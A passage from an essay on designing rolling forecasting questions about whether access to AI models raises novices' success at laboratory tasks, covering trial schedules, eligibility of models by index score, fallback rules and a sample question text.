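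The rule for selecting models must also fit these dates. If the series had counted studies by their first session and accepted only models already on an index on 1 January 2025, Claude Opus 4 would not have qualified because it was released that May, even though participants had it from the first day. It would have qualified under a rule that required a minimum score instead. GPT-5's arrival on day 28 would not have affected whether the trial counted, because the trial needed only one eligible model at the start.

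### Trials every six months and continuous trials

In a post for METR, Righetti proposed a large trial about every six months, which matches half-yearly rounds. One dedicated team on this schedule could supply a study for every round, with the same tasks and the same kind of participants.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so two trials a year at that price would cost $3.8 million. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. He also points out that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants one more model is easy once they are in the laboratory. That is true if everyone in the AI group can use every model, but measuring the new model separately would require another group of participants, which costs much more.

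Staffing may be the tighter limit. The first trial took more than a year in all, so the team would have to start a second while still analysing the first, unless the work gets faster, as Righetti expects.

He also mentions a continuous trial for periods when policymakers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting new participants and observing their performance as developers released new models, so nobody would have to wait for the next trial to begin. If each new participant were randomly assigned to an AI group or a control group, every period would have its own fair comparison, and the results would also show the control group's progress.

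However, the trial would enrol few people per model. If it enrolled 20 novices a month and divided them equally between two groups, it would enrol about 32 people, or 16 per group, in the seven weeks that one model typically leads. At the control group's 2025 success rate, about one of those 16 would complete the core tasks. A participant who needed eight weeks would also usually finish after a stronger model had come out. Over six months, the trial would enrol 60 people per group, which is enough to produce a result for the round but not for each model.

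A forecasting question could use a continuous trial if the researchers fixed the cut-off dates in advance, for example by reporting on everyone who finished between January and June. Otherwise, they could stop and publish when the running result looked interesting, and the question would resolve on an unusually high or low figure.

Righetti limits his proposal to release decisions that are meaningfully reversible. If a trial finds a problem with a closed model, the developer can still tighten its safeguards. He accepts a few months of higher risk if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are intolerable, the gap between trials is too long or the release can't be rolled back, as with open-weight models.

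The condition is reasonable, but it relies on somebody judging that misuse is unlikely before the trial's results are in, and the trial is partly meant to inform that judgement. Until then, the judgement has to rest on benchmarks and smaller tests. Tightening safeguards later can't undo harm already done. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI systems become transformative in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. A half-yearly series would work better as a check on faster indicators than as an early warning. For an open-weight model, a forecast made before the release may be more useful than a trial result that arrives afterwards.

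### Whether enough studies exist to fill the rounds

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists 11 studies from 2023 to 2026, including its own. Only three had 100 participants or more. If a half-yearly question series had required a randomized laboratory trial with at least 50 novices per group, only one study on the list, Active Site's, would have qualified. Six of the seven rounds from January 2023 to June 2026 would have had no qualifying study.

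If the question accepted written attack plans as well as laboratory work, it could count the framework's own trial, in which 527 people planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and 67 experts helped judge the plans. But rounds that alternated between plans and laboratory work would measure different things. Even this trial might fall short of a minimum of 50 people per group, because it had three groups and four kinds of weapon, and an even split would leave about 44 people in each group for each weapon.

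In the same trial, Amazon's researchers tested a model before its release, when it would not have been on any public index, and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The company then changed the model's training and content filters, and follow-up tests no longer exceeded the threshold. One round could therefore contain two opposite results for what the public would regard as one model. The question's author should count the retest if they care about released models, or the original test if they care about capability.

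More results may become available. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to publish the scores of people alone, AI alone and people with AI in their reports on new models, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. These results would fill rounds quickly if the groups were large enough. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median sample of 110 people, so roughly half might meet a minimum of 50 per group, but many of the studies were not about misuse.

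One of their experts also suggested studying staggered product launches. Companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once, so researchers could compare customers who get it early with those who wait. This is cheap and could work for programming or some cybersecurity tasks. It's much less useful for laboratory work, because the company would still need to measure how well its customers performed in the lab.

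If qualifying studies arrive at random, at an average of two a year, about 37% of half-yearly rounds will be empty. If they average one every two years, 78% will be empty. Annual rounds would reduce these figures to about 14% and 61%, so they are the more realistic choice for laboratory tasks until somebody commits to regular trials.

### Fallback rules, in order

A fallback rule determines how a question resolves when the evidence its author wanted doesn't arrive. The rules should apply in a fixed order, and only after the reporting window closes, so that the question doesn't resolve on weaker evidence before a better study appears.

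**A successor clause** comes first because it changes the question least. If nobody publishes a qualifying study of Model A, a study of its successor counts instead, provided the task, participants and safeguards are the same. The question's author should limit which successors count, for example to "the first general-purpose successor", because a model can have several within a year and a result for the last would be weak evidence about the original. Since a successor is usually more capable, the clause makes YES somewhat more likely, and forecasters can allow for that. A rolling question with a minimum score hardly needs the clause, because new models that reach the score qualify automatically.

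The next fallback is **substitute evidence**, ideally a smaller trial of the same kind, although small trials often mislead. If 20% of novices succeed with or without AI, as assumed earlier, a trial with 25 people per group would show the success rate at least doubling about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a trial with 50 per group. The rule must allow either answer, so a small trial that finds no doubling has to count as NO.

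Evidence without new participants is a poorer substitute. Iacono suggests that when a model changes, researchers could retest representative failures or borderline cases instead of repeating a whole study. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a 2026 model in a similar way. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend benchmark-based estimates of uplift as early warning signals. Neither these estimates nor the retests can show how many novices would succeed. An administrator should not use such evidence to resolve a question about people, but can publish it next to an empty round or use it to resolve a separate question about benchmarks.

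**Annulment** comes last. As with a default NO, the administrator should record the reason.

### Correlated rounds and changing indexes

Ten rounds of a rolling question provide much less information about forecasters than ten unrelated questions. The same team may run most of the trials, with the same tasks and similar models, so someone who overestimates novices in one round will probably do so again. If a forecaster's errors in any two rounds have a correlation of 0.5, ten rounds give about as much information about their average error as two independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, they give as much as three or four. A platform that ranks forecasters should therefore not treat every round as a separate test of skill.

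The index can also change. Its publisher may correct a score, add benchmarks or rescale the results, and models near the cut-off may differ by less than the margin of error. Any index that lasts several years has to replace some benchmarks as they saturate. The administrator can protect a round from these changes by saving a dated copy of the index when the round opens. A cut-off defined by rank ("the tenth-ranked model") also stays useful longer than a fixed score such as 150, which would mean something different after a rescaling and which almost every new model would reach within a few years.

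### The invented question, rewritten

The original question set a single deadline, 31 December 2026, and described the AI only as "a frontier AI model". A rolling version could read:

> **Will access to a leading AI model at least double novices' success at a standard laboratory task? (Round 1: January to June 2027)** The task is to make bacteria produce a specified harmless protein at the first attempt. The round resolves YES if the first published study that meets the conditions below finds a success rate in the AI group at least twice that in the control group, and NO if it finds a lower ratio. The rates cover everyone assigned to each group, and confidence intervals do not matter. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the round resolves YES if at least five people in the AI group succeed, and NO otherwise. The researchers must randomly assign at least 50 people to each group, none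 of them with more than two weeks of laboratory experience. The control group must have internet access without AI tools or AI-written search answers. From the first day, the AI group must have access to at least one eligible model, meaning one that scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the model ranked tenth in the copy the administrator saves on 1 December 2026. For a newer model, the administrator will compare the two scores within a single edition of the index. Participants may also use other models, and the researchers may add new releases. All models must have their biological misuse classifiers off, and the researchers or developers must state which safeguards remained. Data collection must last no more than six months and end between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The result must be public by 30 June 2028, and later reanalyses do not count. If no such study is public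 by then, the first published study with at least 25 people in each group that meets all the other conditions decides the answer. If there is none, the administrator will annul the round rather than use benchmark scores to resolve it. Forecasting closes on 31 December 2026. The platform will repeat the question every six months, with each date moved forward by six months and a new copy of the index.

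The task resembles the three-day procedure in the Los Alamos pilot, so a team could test 100 people without an eight-week programme. Growing human cells would have been a poor choice because over half of Active Site's control group succeeded at it, so the success rate could not have doubled. However, success at a short, harmless task is weaker evidence that someone could carry out an attack.

Under the same rules, the invented trial of Model A would belong to a round for January to June 2026, with a reporting window ending on 30 June 2027. Its result, published on 1 February 2027, would resolve that round YES if Model A was eligible and its classifiers were off.

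The table compares this version with the original and with the model-specific and study-specific drafts. A platform can also use a study-specific question whenever a team announces a trial and the rolling question for everything else.

| Event | Original question | Model-specific question | Study-specific question | Rolling question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result comes out after the end of 2026 | Resolves NO at the deadline | The result counts until 31 December 2027 | The result counts if it meets the reporting deadline for that study | The result counts for up to 12 months after its round ends |
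| A newer model supersedes the tested one before publication | Forecasters can dispute whether the model is still "frontier" | The result counts, but only for the named build | The result counts, whichever models the researchers used | The result counts for its own round, and later rounds cover newer models |
| Researchers test a version with its safeguards off | The result counts in the same way as a test of the deployed version | The result counts if the biological misuse classifiers were off, as the draft requires | The result counts, whichever version the researchers used | The result counts if the biological misuse classifiers were off, as the rules require |
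| Nobody publishes a qualifying study | Resolves NO | The administrator annuls the question | The administrator annuls the question | A smaller trial decides. Without one, the administrator annuls the round and the series continues |
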